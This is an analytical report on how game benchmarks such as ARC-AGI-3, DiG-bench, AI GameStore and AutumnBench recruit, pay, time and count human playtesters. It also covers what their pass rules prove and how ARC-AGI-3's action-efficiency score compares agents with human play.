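The ARC Prize Foundation tested its hand-built environments on members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's blog describes weekly sessions, but according to *ARC-AGI-3* they took place on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays.

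A session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for every environment they finished. Staff didn't mention ARC Prize or AI. Participants got the same short prompt as the models and learned which actions were available, but had no instructions for any particular game.

Participants then played one environment after another, with a single attempt at each. After 20 minutes on an environment they got a reminder to finish, and after 30 minutes they had to stop. They could restart the current level at any time but couldn't go back to one they had completed. After finding a solution, some people restarted the level to solve it in fewer moves.

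Afterwards, the foundation discarded sessions in which people had made little effort.

The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, but the blog lists 458 participants. Neither source explains the difference. The lower figure may leave out people whose sessions the foundation discarded, or the two counts may come from different dates.

If each of the 486 people came once, their fees totaled between $56,000 and $68,000, and their bonuses at most about $14,500. Together, fees and bonuses come to roughly $400 to $600 for each of the 135 environments in the finished benchmark, not counting staff and venue costs.

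Other benchmarks have used very different arrangements. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds of testing between November 2024 and May 2025 for the benchmark of the same name, the foundation's earlier set of static puzzles. Up to 34 people at a time worked individually on computers in a conference room.

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested people online on AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds they programmed themselves. Players first explore a world freely, with no goal. They then have to predict a hidden part of the screen, spot when a rule changes, or arrange part of the grid in a given way.

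| Benchmark | People | Where they played | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 members of the public | Conference room | 90-minute sessions |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 (or 458) members of the public | Testing centre | Up to 30 minutes per game, in 90-minute sessions |
| DiG-bench | Academics, students and puzzle enthusiasts | Private website | Over an hour for some games |
| AI GameStore | 106 paid online participants | Online | Two minutes per game |
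| AutumnBench | 517 paid online participants | Online | No set limit on exploring |

### Whom to recruit, and what "untrained" means

"Untrained" can mean that players have not practiced the benchmark's games, were not selected for skill, or have no experience with games at all. The benchmarks differ in which of these descriptions fit their players.

ARC-AGI-3's participants had never seen the environments, and the foundation didn't select them for any ability. But it didn't try to balance the group either, and people who can attend a weekday session in San Francisco may not be typical of the general public. Some had probably played video games for years.

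Participants got through about nine environments on average, so they also gained practice during the session. By the ninth, a player has probably learned that the first level is easy and that a shrinking bar may show how many moves are left. A model that starts every game with no memory of the others doesn't have this advantage. Builders can measure the effect by giving each person the games in a random order and comparing early plays with late ones.

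Repeat visits add more practice. ARC-AGI-2's 407 participants attended 515 sittings, so 108 were return visits. Returning participants may have seen new puzzles each time, but they already knew the format.

DiG-bench's players were untrained only in the sense that they were new to the games. They tended to be people who enjoy solving puzzles. Battleday and colleagues invited people through personal and professional networks, contacted academics, asked professors to nominate students, and approached puzzle-solving communities.

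Recruiting enthusiasts is sensible if the aim is only to confirm that somebody can win, as it was here. If they can't beat a game, it may well be broken or far too hard. But their results don't represent people in general. On levels that both had beaten, the enthusiasts took an average of 49 steps and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 46, so this compares Gemini only with keen puzzle solvers.

AI GameStore has a different problem because some of its participants had probably played the original games. Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people with an average age of 39 through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and an ethics board approved the experiment. None of them could have practised on the adaptations, which a language model had written for the benchmark. But the originals came from the top of the charts, so someone's first attempt at the Angry Birds adaptation may draw on years of playing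 Angry Birds.

AutumnBench's players may have had a similar advantage in some worlds. Warrier and colleagues classify 14 of the 43 worlds as resembling known board or puzzle games, and six as resembling Atari games.

None of these studies tried to recruit people with no experience of games. Such people would be hard to find in many countries and would be unusual in other ways too. It's more practical to ask participants about their gaming experience and check whether it affects their results.

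Chollet and colleagues asked ARC-AGI-2 participants about technology, programming, mathematics and puzzles, among other things, and found no clear relationship between their answers and their performance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) presents this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving rather than specialised skills. The result may not carry over to ARC-AGI-3, where video game experience could help.

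Builders may also need to screen out people who would fail because of something other than their reasoning. AutumnBench accepted only English speakers and excluded colour-blind people. A benchmark with 16 colours, like ARC-AGI-3, might also need to screen for colour blindness, or use colours that everyone can tell apart.

### Testing in person or online

Online testing is convenient and can reach people far from any testing centre, but the builder can't see what players are doing or always be sure that they are new to a game. During the ARC-AGI-3 preview, ARC Prize collected many plays through its website but decided not to use them for scoring. A player whose account showed no earlier plays might still have tried the game before logging in.

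Online players can also ask an AI for help. DiG-bench's games would be especially easy to copy into a chatbot because they consist of short strings. AI GameStore's games would be harder to copy because they run in real time and the player has only two minutes.

AI help probably wasn't a serious problem in the older studies. The best of the five models that Warrier and colleagues first tested on AutumnBench scored 27.5%, and their human baseline was 90.2%, so the model's advice would more likely have lowered a person's score than raised it. In DiG-bench, the models with the basic harness together beat only 57 of the 70 games, while people beat all 70, so help from those models is unlikely to explain every human win.

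Now that GPT-6 Astra almost reaches a full score on ARC-AGI-3, there is a much greater risk that some of the "human" results from online playtests of similar new games come from a model.

Supervised testing in person is the most reliable solution. A builder who has to test online can record the time of every action and look for suspicious patterns, such as long pauses followed by a run of perfect moves. After players finish, DiG-bench also asks them to describe how they think the game works. Someone who only copied moves might find this difficult, although a chatbot could write the description too.

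### What to tell the players

Players should know how to use the interface but not how the game works. ARC-AGI-2's participants completed a tutorial on the interface before seeing any puzzles. AutumnBench's tutorial also explained the type of task that would follow exploration, and the researchers excluded people who failed comprehension checks.

DiG-bench also tells human players that the games aren't easy, that nothing will make sense at first, and that this is normal. This reassurance may stop some people from giving up early. Models get almost the same information about levels, lives and steps, but instead of the reassurance, DiG-bench promises them a bonus for each level they reach.

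Warrier and colleagues tested whether such differences matter. On eight of the AutumnBench worlds, they gave three models the worked examples from the human tutorial. The average score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.18 to 0.22 (out of 1), Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 0.17, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 0.26 to 0.14. With so few tasks, these changes could be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that the models did worse than people because they lacked the tutorial.

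In ARC-AGI-3, people and models received the same instructions, but people saw coloured pictures while models read grids of numbers. The test was therefore not necessarily equal, although ARC Prize writes that both received identical information.

In AutumnBench, the interface may have affected a finding about how people explore. The human version keeps running at three to eight frames per second and records a "do nothing" action if the player does nothing. Models have unlimited time and have to choose this action deliberately.

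Warrier and colleagues found that doing nothing made up 12.5% of people's actions and restarting another 12.5%, while the two together made up less than 7% of every model's actions. They suggest that models fail to see how much they could learn by waiting or restarting. But the interface automatically enters a "do nothing" action when a person hesitates for a third of a second, which might explain much of the difference in waiting.

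The evidence about restarts is stronger, because restarting required pressing a button. People restarted at least once in each of the 43 worlds, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of them.

Because AI GameStore pauses its games for the models, many of them take at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of a game. A model still has to choose a whole second of moves at once, so Ying and colleagues checked whether slow reactions could explain the models' poor results. The models did about as badly on games that need little timing as on the full set, so slow reactions are probably not the main reason.

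Builders must also decide whether players may take notes or look back at earlier moves. DiG-bench recommends pen and paper and shows the full history of the game to both people and models. Without notes or a history, people have to remember what each action did, so they could fail because of poor memory rather than poor reasoning.

### How to pay them

A fixed fee pays people for their time, and a bonus gives them a reason to try. In ARC-AGI-3, the fee made up most of participants' pay, and someone who finished nine environments would have earned only $45 in bonuses.

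But a bonus for each finished game also gives people a reason to skip hard ones. Suppose the bonus is $5 and a stuck player expects a 50% chance of finishing with another ten minutes of play. Staying is worth $2.50 on average. Spending those ten minutes on two easier games, each with an 80% chance of success, is worth $8 on average.

A few of ARC-AGI-3's participants rushed through the environments and often gave up on difficult ones to try a larger number of easy ones. The foundation thinks they misunderstood the incentive, but they may have understood it well, because skipping hard games can increase a participant's earnings under these rules.

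The foundation paid $5 per solution in both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but the median successful attempt took 2.2 minutes in ARC-AGI-2 and 8.1 minutes in ARC-AGI-3. The bonus per minute of successful work was therefore about a quarter as large in ARC-AGI-3, which may have given participants less reason to keep trying.

Builders could instead pay a bonus for each level, with more for later levels, so that people earn something for getting further in a hard game. They could also give everyone a fixed set of games and a fixed time for each, so that skipping one game doesn't free up time for another. AI GameStore assigned each participant ten random games for two minutes each, which gave about 11 plays per game.

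A very large bonus could create a new problem online, because it would also make cheating more profitable.

### How long they may play

ARC-AGI-3's time limit seems to have mattered less than people's willingness to continue. Half of the recorded failures ended within 5.9 minutes, long before the 20-minute reminder. Most of these players probably gave up, though some may have reached the end of the session. Those who gave up may have found the game too hard, been bored, or hoped for an easier one.

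DiG-bench players need more time than ARC-AGI-3 players because the games are longer. Some people played a single DiG-bench game for over an hour without a break, and one wrote that they were still trying to solve the puzzles during dinner. A 30-minute limit, which suits ARC-AGI-3 better, could have caused some of these players to fail games they won.

AI GameStore gives players two minutes with each game, which is enough to compare how quickly they start scoring in casual games. Players can restart within that time, but they don't return later. Many may not reach the harder levels, and a player who spends the first minute experimenting has only one minute left to use what they learned. Such a short limit would make little sense for a benchmark that tests whether players can discover complicated rules.

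A builder can choose a time limit by first letting a small group play without one. If most of the people who win need 15 minutes, a ten-minute limit would mainly test speed. A two-hour limit would be expensive, and few people would use all of it.

### Which plays to count

In ARC-AGI-3, a play counts as an attempt only if it has more than 30 actions and lasts less than 30 minutes. The action minimum excludes people who barely looked at a game, but also people who quickly decided they couldn't solve it. Taken literally, the time limit excludes anyone who was still trying at 30 minutes.

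These rules may have removed many plays. Participants got through about nine environments per session, but the 2,893 recorded attempts average only six per person. Even if everyone attended just one session, about a third of the plays are missing. If most of the missing plays were failures, the remaining attempts make the environments look easier than they were.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues set a much lower threshold, counting more than five seconds spent viewing a puzzle as an attempt. A person who looks for ten seconds and moves on is therefore counted as having failed, which makes it hard to compare success rates between the two benchmarks.

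It is reasonable to exclude people who made no effort, because their failures reveal little about the game. But many people also give up quickly when they find a game too hard, and if a builder excludes them, the remaining group will do better than the public would. The foundation describes the behaviour that led it to discard sessions but gives no exact rule, so other researchers can't tell how much the exclusions affected the results.

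It's safer to set the rule for excluding participants before testing and to base it on something other than the game itself. AutumnBench, for example, excluded people who failed separate attention checks. Even with these checks, Warrier and colleagues found large differences between participants, which they believe often came from differences in effort rather than ability. They therefore built their human baseline from the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each task instead of the average. This reduces the influence of careless players, but also of careful players who failed.

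### Sending failures back to the designer

When too few people finish an environment, the designer first needs to know where they stopped. ARC Prize's published results for the public environments show how different the patterns can be:

- In cd82, eight of 11 players finished all six levels. The other three completed no more than two, so everyone who got through the third level went on to finish. ARC Prize concludes that the game is hard to get into, but not hard overall.
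- In lf52, four of 11 players finished all ten levels, and another four completed nine. For those four, the final level was the only obstacle.

These environments passed the test, but a designer can read the results of an environment that fails in the same way. A problem like cd82's calls for clearer early levels, while one like lf52's may call for an easier ending or an extra level to prepare players for it.

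The foundation watches step-by-step replays to learn why people stopped, since the numbers alone can't show this. Players who fail the last of ten levels may not understand it, or they may have run out of time. A replay can show that a player never tried one of the controls, kept testing the same wrong idea, or knew what to do but made a mistake. Each of these problems needs a different change to the game.

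DiG-bench's written descriptions could add something that a replay may not show, such as a win based on a wrong theory.

After changing the game, the designer has to test it on new people, because anyone who played the old version already knows some of the rules. At ten players per test, a game revised twice needs 30 people. Each of them can test several other games in the same session, which lowers the cost per game. With three sessions a week, a developer can watch Monday's replays, fix a small problem and have new players try the game on Wednesday.

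ARC Prize dealt with failures differently for ARC-AGI-2. It wrote more puzzles than it needed, tested them in large batches and left out those that were too hard. Discarding puzzles was practical because people needed only about two minutes to test each one. A game with six or more levels takes longer to build and test, so it often makes sense to repair it instead of discarding it.

Every new group of testers gives a bad game another chance to pass by luck, so builders should record how many versions they tested and use only the results from the final one. They also need to repeat the machine checks, since a change that helps people may make the game easy to win with random moves.

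### What to publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes a list of what developers should disclose about a human baseline. Most of it applies equally well to games:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them
- how well they did
- the conditions of the test, including the resources they could use
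- any differences between the human test and the AI test
- the reason for the choice of human summary figure, if it is neither an average nor the same measure used for the models

The most relevant qualification for a game benchmark is probably experience with similar games. Players' resources include notes, the history of earlier moves, internet access and time. A choice like AutumnBench's 80th percentile needs a stated reason, which Warrier and colleagues give.

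Publishing each human play lets others check the summarized results. Ying and colleagues released the human data for their ten public games, and ARC Prize released replays of its 25 public environments. According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, exactly ten people tested each environment. The published list has between 10 and 15 plays for 24 of the public environments, but 54 for lp85. ARC Prize doesn't explain why lp85 has so many more.

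## What a successful playtest proves

ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench both report that people can beat 100% of their games. ARC-AGI-3 reaches that figure because the foundation revises or drops any environment that fewer than two of about ten players finish. Any benchmark built this way reaches 100%, however hard most people find its games. DiG-bench needs only one player to beat each game.

Neither rule shows how many people can win a particular game, or how many games a particular person can win. Suppose ten people play the same ten games and each wins two. If the wins are spread evenly across the games, every game has two winners and passes ARC-AGI-3's rule. Humans as a group have then beaten 100% of the games, although each person has beaten only 20%.

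### One person, the average person and a whole panel

The older ARC puzzles show how far apart these figures can be. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk on the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Most participants got five random puzzles, with three tries at each, and learned after each try only whether their answer was right. About 10 to 12 people attempted each puzzle.

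The average success rate on the 400 evaluation puzzles was 64.2%, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none.

| Benchmark | Average success rate | Share that people beat |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, training puzzles | 76.2% | 98.8% (at least one person) |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation puzzles | 64.2% | 98.8% (at least one person) |
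| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% | 100% (at least two people) |
| ARC-AGI-3, public environments | 42% | 100% (at least two people) |
| DiG-bench | – | 100% (at least one person) |

The 98.8% figure is more informative than the 100% figures for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 because LeGris and colleagues kept the puzzles that nobody solved, so their result could have been much lower. It also doesn't depend on a few exceptional people, since more than 90% of the puzzles had at least three solvers. Ten puzzles had no solver, but LeGris and colleagues point out that failure by a group of about ten people doesn't make a puzzle unsolvable.

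A human score can also come from one person. Chollet and colleagues mention that two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. These scores are far more impressive than the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 because a single person achieved each one. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize explained that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, while the combined answers of five to ten people would include a correct one for every question.

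Other writers often miss this distinction. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, says "expert panels" solved all of ARC-AGI-2, although the testers were members of the general public. The Decoder's article on the launch of the newer benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, says humans solve its environments "with ease", but the published playthroughs don't support that description.

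### How often people won the public environments

The 42% success rate in ARC-AGI-3's public environments is an average of very different results. The table shows the number of winners and players for each environment, based on the plays that ARC Prize published.

| Share of players who won | Environments |
|---|---|
| All | r11l (10 of 10) |
| More than half | cd82 (8 of 11), tu93 (9 of 13), sc25 (10 of 15), m0r0 (7 of 11), vc33 (6 of 10) |
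| Exactly half | ar25 (5 of 10), cn04 (6 of 12), sk48 (7 of 14), tr87 (6 of 12) |
| From a third to half | ls20 (6 of 13), re86 (5 of 11), tn36 (6 of 14), sb26 (5 of 12), ft09 (4 of 10), dc22 (4 of 11), lf52 (4 of 11), s5i5 (4 of 11), wa30 (5 of 14) |
| Less than a third | ka59 (3 of 10), lp85 (15 of 54), su15 (3 of 13), g50t (3 of 14), sp80 (2 of 12), bp35 (2 of 14) |

François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote in a Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3* that two to eight of the ten players beat each game, and usually five or more. In the public set, 16 of the 25 games had at least five winners, but several of those had well over ten players. At least half the players won in only ten of the 25 games.

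Another participant in the discussion proposed imagining a player who copies a randomly chosen tester in each game. On the public set, this player would complete 45% of the environments on average. This is slightly higher than the 42% success rate across all plays because it gives every environment equal weight, whereas lp85, which has a low success rate, accounts for nearly a sixth of the plays.

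Counting only complete wins makes people look less capable than they were. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 1,614 completed levels from 340 plays of the public environments, nearly two-thirds of the levels those players could have completed. In bp35, only two of the 14 players finished all nine levels, but ten completed at least six. But in sp80, the other environment with two winners, seven of the 12 players completed no more than two of the six levels.

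The results don't show that any one person could beat the whole set. Each session covered only about nine environments, so the study wasn't designed to find such a person. If wins in different environments were independent, the chance that a random tester would win all 25 would be about one in 5 billion. Someone who is good at one of these games is probably good at others, so the real chance must be higher, but the published totals can't show by how much.

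The 42% probably overstates how often people beat the benchmark as a whole, because the released plays don't include the 110 private environments, which are significantly harder for both people and AI, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The private environments did have to pass the same two-winner rule.

### The chance that a hard game passes

Let p be the share of people who can beat a game on a first attempt, and suppose ten randomly chosen people try it. The game fails ARC-AGI-3's rule if nobody wins or if exactly one person does. Its chance of passing is therefore

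1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹.

If 10% of people can beat the game, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten players wins and a 39% chance that exactly one does, which leaves a 26% chance of passing. The table also shows the chance of passing if the rule requires one winner out of ten.

| Share of people who can beat the game | Passes with one winner | Passes with two winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.4% |
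| 5% | 40% | 9% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% |

The two-winner rule usually rejects games that almost nobody can beat, and it rarely rejects games that half of people can beat. It does little to distinguish a game that 30% of people can beat from one that 50% can.

The two-solver rule also gets easier to pass as more people play. A game that 10% of people can beat passes 42% of the time with 14 players, the number who played bp35, and 98% of the time with 54, the number who played lp85. Builders should fix the number of players in advance or require a minimum percentage of winners. In ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each puzzle, so the two-solver minimum could be everyone who tried it or only a fifth of them.

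DiG-bench's one-winner rule is harder to interpret because Battleday and colleagues don't report how many playtesters tried each game. If 40 people try a game that only 5% of people can beat, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them wins.

If two out of ten people win, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from roughly 3% to 56%. Two or more wins would be very unlikely if fewer than 3% of people could beat the game, as would two or fewer wins if more than 56% could. The same result could therefore come from a game that nearly everyone fails or from one that slightly more than half of people can beat. Even this range assumes that the ten players are a random sample of the people the claim is about, which volunteers at a San Francisco testing centre may not be.

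### Why testing many candidates matters

When a builder tests hundreds of games, some very hard ones will pass by luck. Suppose half the population can beat each of 100 candidate games, and only 10% can beat each of another 100. On average, 99 of the easier games and 26 of the hard ones pass, so about a fifth of the finished benchmark consists of games that 90% of people can't beat.

The recorded results make hard games that pass look easier than they are. A game that 10% of people can beat passes only if, by chance, more of its ten testers win than expected. Such games average 2.3 winners out of ten when they pass, so their recorded success rate is 23%, more than twice the true rate.

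Nobody knows how many of ARC-AGI-3's 414 candidates were this hard, so we can't tell from the example how many such games passed. Some could well have been, since ARC Prize's two-person rule rejected a collection of very difficult puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Revision also gave hard games in ARC-AGI-3 more chances to pass. If 10% of people can beat a game and its developer changes it twice without making it any easier, it has a 60% chance of passing at least one of its three tests.

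A second test with new players solves most of this problem. In the example with 200 candidates, 98 of the easier games but only seven of the hard ones would pass both tests, which cuts the share of hard games from 21% to 7%. If the builder publishes only the second test's results, lucky results in the first test no longer inflate the success rates. The rates could still be slightly too high if the builder also uses the second test to reject games.

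### How many players a stronger claim needs

A builder can claim that most people can beat a game only if the confidence interval for its win rate lies entirely above 50%. With ten players, at least nine have to win. Of the public environments, only r11l meets this standard. The intervals for bp35, sp80 and lp85 lie entirely below 50%, so most people similar to the testers would probably fail them under the same conditions. For the other 21 environments, the data don't show whether most people would win.

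The number of players needed depends on how far the true success rate is from 50%. To have an 80% chance of showing that most people can beat a game, a builder needs about:

- 20 players if 80% of people can beat it
- 50 players if 70% can
- 200 players if 60% can

Measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 players. For all 135 environments, that would mean 13,500 plays. At nine plays per session, the foundation would need 1,500 sessions and pay between $170,000 and $210,000 in attendance fees alone.

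An average for the whole benchmark requires far fewer plays of each game, because it combines the plays of every game. Ten plays of each of 135 environments make 1,350, enough to estimate the testers' overall success rate to within about three percentage points if the plays are independent. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice, since the same people played several games. The foundation could therefore give a fairly precise average for the private environments by publishing its existing totals, without revealing anything about the games. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for developers to report this kind of uncertainty alongside any human result.

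Claims about how an AI system ranks among people need a different kind of study. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculating what percentage of them the system outperforms. A system above the median would match at least half of the sample. As a high bar, Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best score, because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A panel's combined result has a similar weakness, since it can only rise as more people take part.

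### What even two winners establish

The two-winner rule is still useful. A win by an untrained person shows that the game gives players enough information to work out the rules, that the controls work and that the limits on time and steps are not too tight. One genuine win is enough to show this, and a second protects against a recording error or a player who happened to know something unusual. Luck is unlikely to explain either win, since a player has to complete at least six levels and the foundation rejects later levels that random play can beat.

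A successful solve is also more robust evidence than an average score, because the puzzle remains solvable whatever later players are paid. LeGris and colleagues distinguish competence, meaning what people are able to do, from performance, meaning what they actually do in a given test. Their averages describe the performance of internet workers at a particular rate of pay, and might change with different pay or time pressure.

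Some of the failed plays in ARC-AGI-3 probably reflect performance rather than competence, since many players seem to have given up early. With more patience, the same people might have won more than 42% of their plays. But counting the plays that the foundation left out could lower the figure. About a third of the plays may be missing from the study as a whole. If the same share is missing for the public environments, and all of those plays were failures, the success rate would fall to about 28%.

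AI systems should also get the benefit of the doubt when they fail a game. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises AI studies for assuming that accuracy on a benchmark is a good measure of a model's underlying competence. In DiG-bench, most models had only one run at each game, while the human result combines the successes of different people. Opus 5, the best model with the basic harness, beat 50 of the 70 games, but the eight models with that harness together beat 57.

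The launch of ARC-AGI-3 compared the panel's 100% with individual models' scores of less than 1%. This comparison is misleading because the human figure counts environments that anyone on a panel completed, while a model's score measures how efficiently that one model played. momom2, a poster on the LessWrong forum, estimated from the paper's graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. momom2 also called the comparison "basically p-hacking", a term for trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. That accusation goes too far, because the foundation states its two-winner rule openly and the rule has a sensible purpose.

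### Which conclusions need typical players

A single human win is enough to rule out the game as the cause of a model's failure. If the model has had a fair number of tries, the win also shows that some people have an ability the model lacks.

Whether that counts against calling the model generally intelligent depends on the definition. *ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can", as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, one game that some untrained person can learn and the model can't is enough to show that the model isn't AGI, regardless of how the average person does. A critic in the Hacker News discussion objected that if ordinary people are generally intelligent, a test most of them fail can't be a test of general intelligence. A model that fails such a test may indeed be as capable as an ordinary person, but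 the objection doesn't refute the foundation's narrower claim that the model hasn't matched everything people can do.

Claims that a game is easy for people, that a model does worse than most people, or that a model has reached the level of an average person all require typical human results. In March 2026 the choice of human figure made little difference, because the leading models completed so little that they would have trailed any plausible average. The choice matters much more for a mid-range model. A model that completed 60% of the public environments would look 40 points worse than "humans", even though it would have done better than the average tester.

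The panel's 100% makes a model's very high score look less impressive than it is. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which means it completed practically every environment in its test. That only equals the panel's result, but no individual tester is known to have done the same.

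## Scoring an agent against human play

An agent can be close to people on one measure and far behind them on another. Suppose it completes the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck. It scores 0% if the builder counts only games won and 60% if the builder counts completed levels. If the builder also compares the agent's number of actions with people's, the score can be as low as 11.25%. Other builders compare points, have a judge estimate how far the agent got, or measure how much it improves with practice.

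### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). For each level, it compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation:

1. Divide h by a. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, its efficiency is 0.5.
2. Square the result, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25, and reduce anything above 1.15 to 1.15. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0.
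3. Average the levels of the environment, using each level's number as its weight. With five levels the weights add up to 15, so the last level counts for a third of the score and the first for a fifteenth.
4. Limit the average to the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that completes four levels out of five can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

In symbols, the score for a completed level is

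S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

and the score for an environment with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

The benchmark score is the average of E over all environments.

Here is the calculation for the agent that got stuck, with a baseline of 10 actions on every level:

| Level (and weight) | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
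|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.1875 |
| 4 | Failed | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | Not reached | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.6875, and dividing by 15 gives 11.25%. The limit for three completed levels is 6/15, or 40%, so it makes no difference here.

The foundation scores each level separately because levels differ in length. In the environment vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five, so the first level would barely affect a score computed from total actions. The foundation gives later levels more weight because a player can sometimes win the early ones by luck.

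The weights also mean that experimenting in early levels lowers the score less. An agent that takes 40 actions on level 1 and 10 on each of the other four scores 93.75%. If it takes the 40 actions on level 5 instead, it scores 68.75%, even though it still takes 80 actions in total.

The cap of 1.15 prevents one shortcut from dominating the result. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds a bug that wins the level in two, its efficiency is 10, which would become 100 after squaring if there were no cap.

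Sources are inconsistent about whether this cap applies before or after squaring. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies it before, which would allow a level score of 132.25%, but the paper's text and the current documentation both give a maximum of 115%. Han and colleagues, who used the official scorer, give the formula with the cap after squaring. The order can change an agent's score. For example, an agent that takes eight actions on each of the first four levels and 15 on the last gets 91.5% under the official rule, but would get 100% under the printed formula.

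### Whose actions set the baseline

The baseline for a level is the upper median of the action counts of the people who completed it. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's action count. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize excluded the best player to avoid relying on an exceptional performance. But the second-best result could still depend on luck. ARC Prize found that in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could prevent a player from matching the lowest action count, however well they played afterwards. Because one unlucky guess could dominate the score against such a tight baseline, ARC Prize switched to the median on 14 April 2026.

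On the same day, it raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, some test players had scored below 100% despite beating the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one. Good levels can now offset a weak one. With a baseline of 10, an agent that takes nine actions on each of four levels and 14 on level 3 gets 100%, where the old cap would have given it 90%. So a perfect score no longer means, as ARC Prize puts it, that the AI matched the median on every level, though it still requires completing every level. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that borrows RHAE, makes the same point about its own version.

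The median made less difference on the hardest levels. When only two or three people complete a level, the upper median is still the second-best player's result. In ARC Prize's published plays, only two or three people completed the last level in five of the 25 public environments, and the last level has the most weight.

People who fail a level don't affect its baseline. In bp35, six of the 14 players completed level 8, but only two completed level 9, so the baseline for level 9 is the slower of those two. A score of 100% therefore means playing about as efficiently as the median successful player. That is a higher standard than matching the average tester, since people won only 42% of the public plays.

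ARC Prize estimates that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The dates of older results also matter when comparing them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* shows that squaring and level weights were not added until 9 March 2026, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 public games on the day the baseline changed.

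The launch scores differ between sources. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper about an agent for these games, gives 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. The version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April gives 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.50%. The new rules can't lower the score of an unchanged run, so GPT-5.4's drop must have another cause, such as a different run or setting. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model was best.

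### The case for and against squaring

The foundation argues for squaring the ratio because a plain ratio is too generous to inefficient play, since an agent that needs twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit. Squaring also gives almost no credit to agents that win by trying everything.

| Agent's actions compared with the baseline | Plain ratio | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 83% | 69% |
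| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times | 20% | 4% |

The foundation also says that squaring more clearly separates near-human play from much worse play. The table supports this for agents close to the baseline, where going from twice the human number of actions to the same number gains 75 points with squaring and 50 without. But going from five times the human number to twice gains only 21 points with squaring and 30 without. Squaring therefore makes progress harder to see among slow agents, and most models were slow when the benchmark came out.

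momom2 objects that the metric punishes anything below human level, can't measure anything above it, and is close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. The last part is exaggerated, because an agent that takes 50% more actions than the baseline still gets 44%, and the baseline is no longer a near-best player. The other two complaints have more to them.

Squaring magnifies errors in the baseline. If a different group of testers had produced a baseline of 12 actions instead of 10, an agent that took more than 12 actions would score 44% higher for the same play. A baseline difference this large is quite possible, since only a handful of people completed some levels.

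The scoring also penalizes uneven play. A player who takes half the baseline number of actions on one level and double on another scores 115% and 25%, which average 70% if the levels have equal weight. For this reason, many people who win an environment probably score below 100%, even if they are typical of the winners.

Han and colleagues' results show that the score reveals little about play above the human level. With their harness, Claude Opus 5 scored exactly 100 on the public games using 7,302 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. In 19 of the 25 games, it could have used twice as many actions and still stayed below the human baseline. Reporting the number of actions alongside the score, as Han and colleagues do, largely solves this problem. *Witness* also publishes uncapped scores and a comparison with the shortest possible solution.

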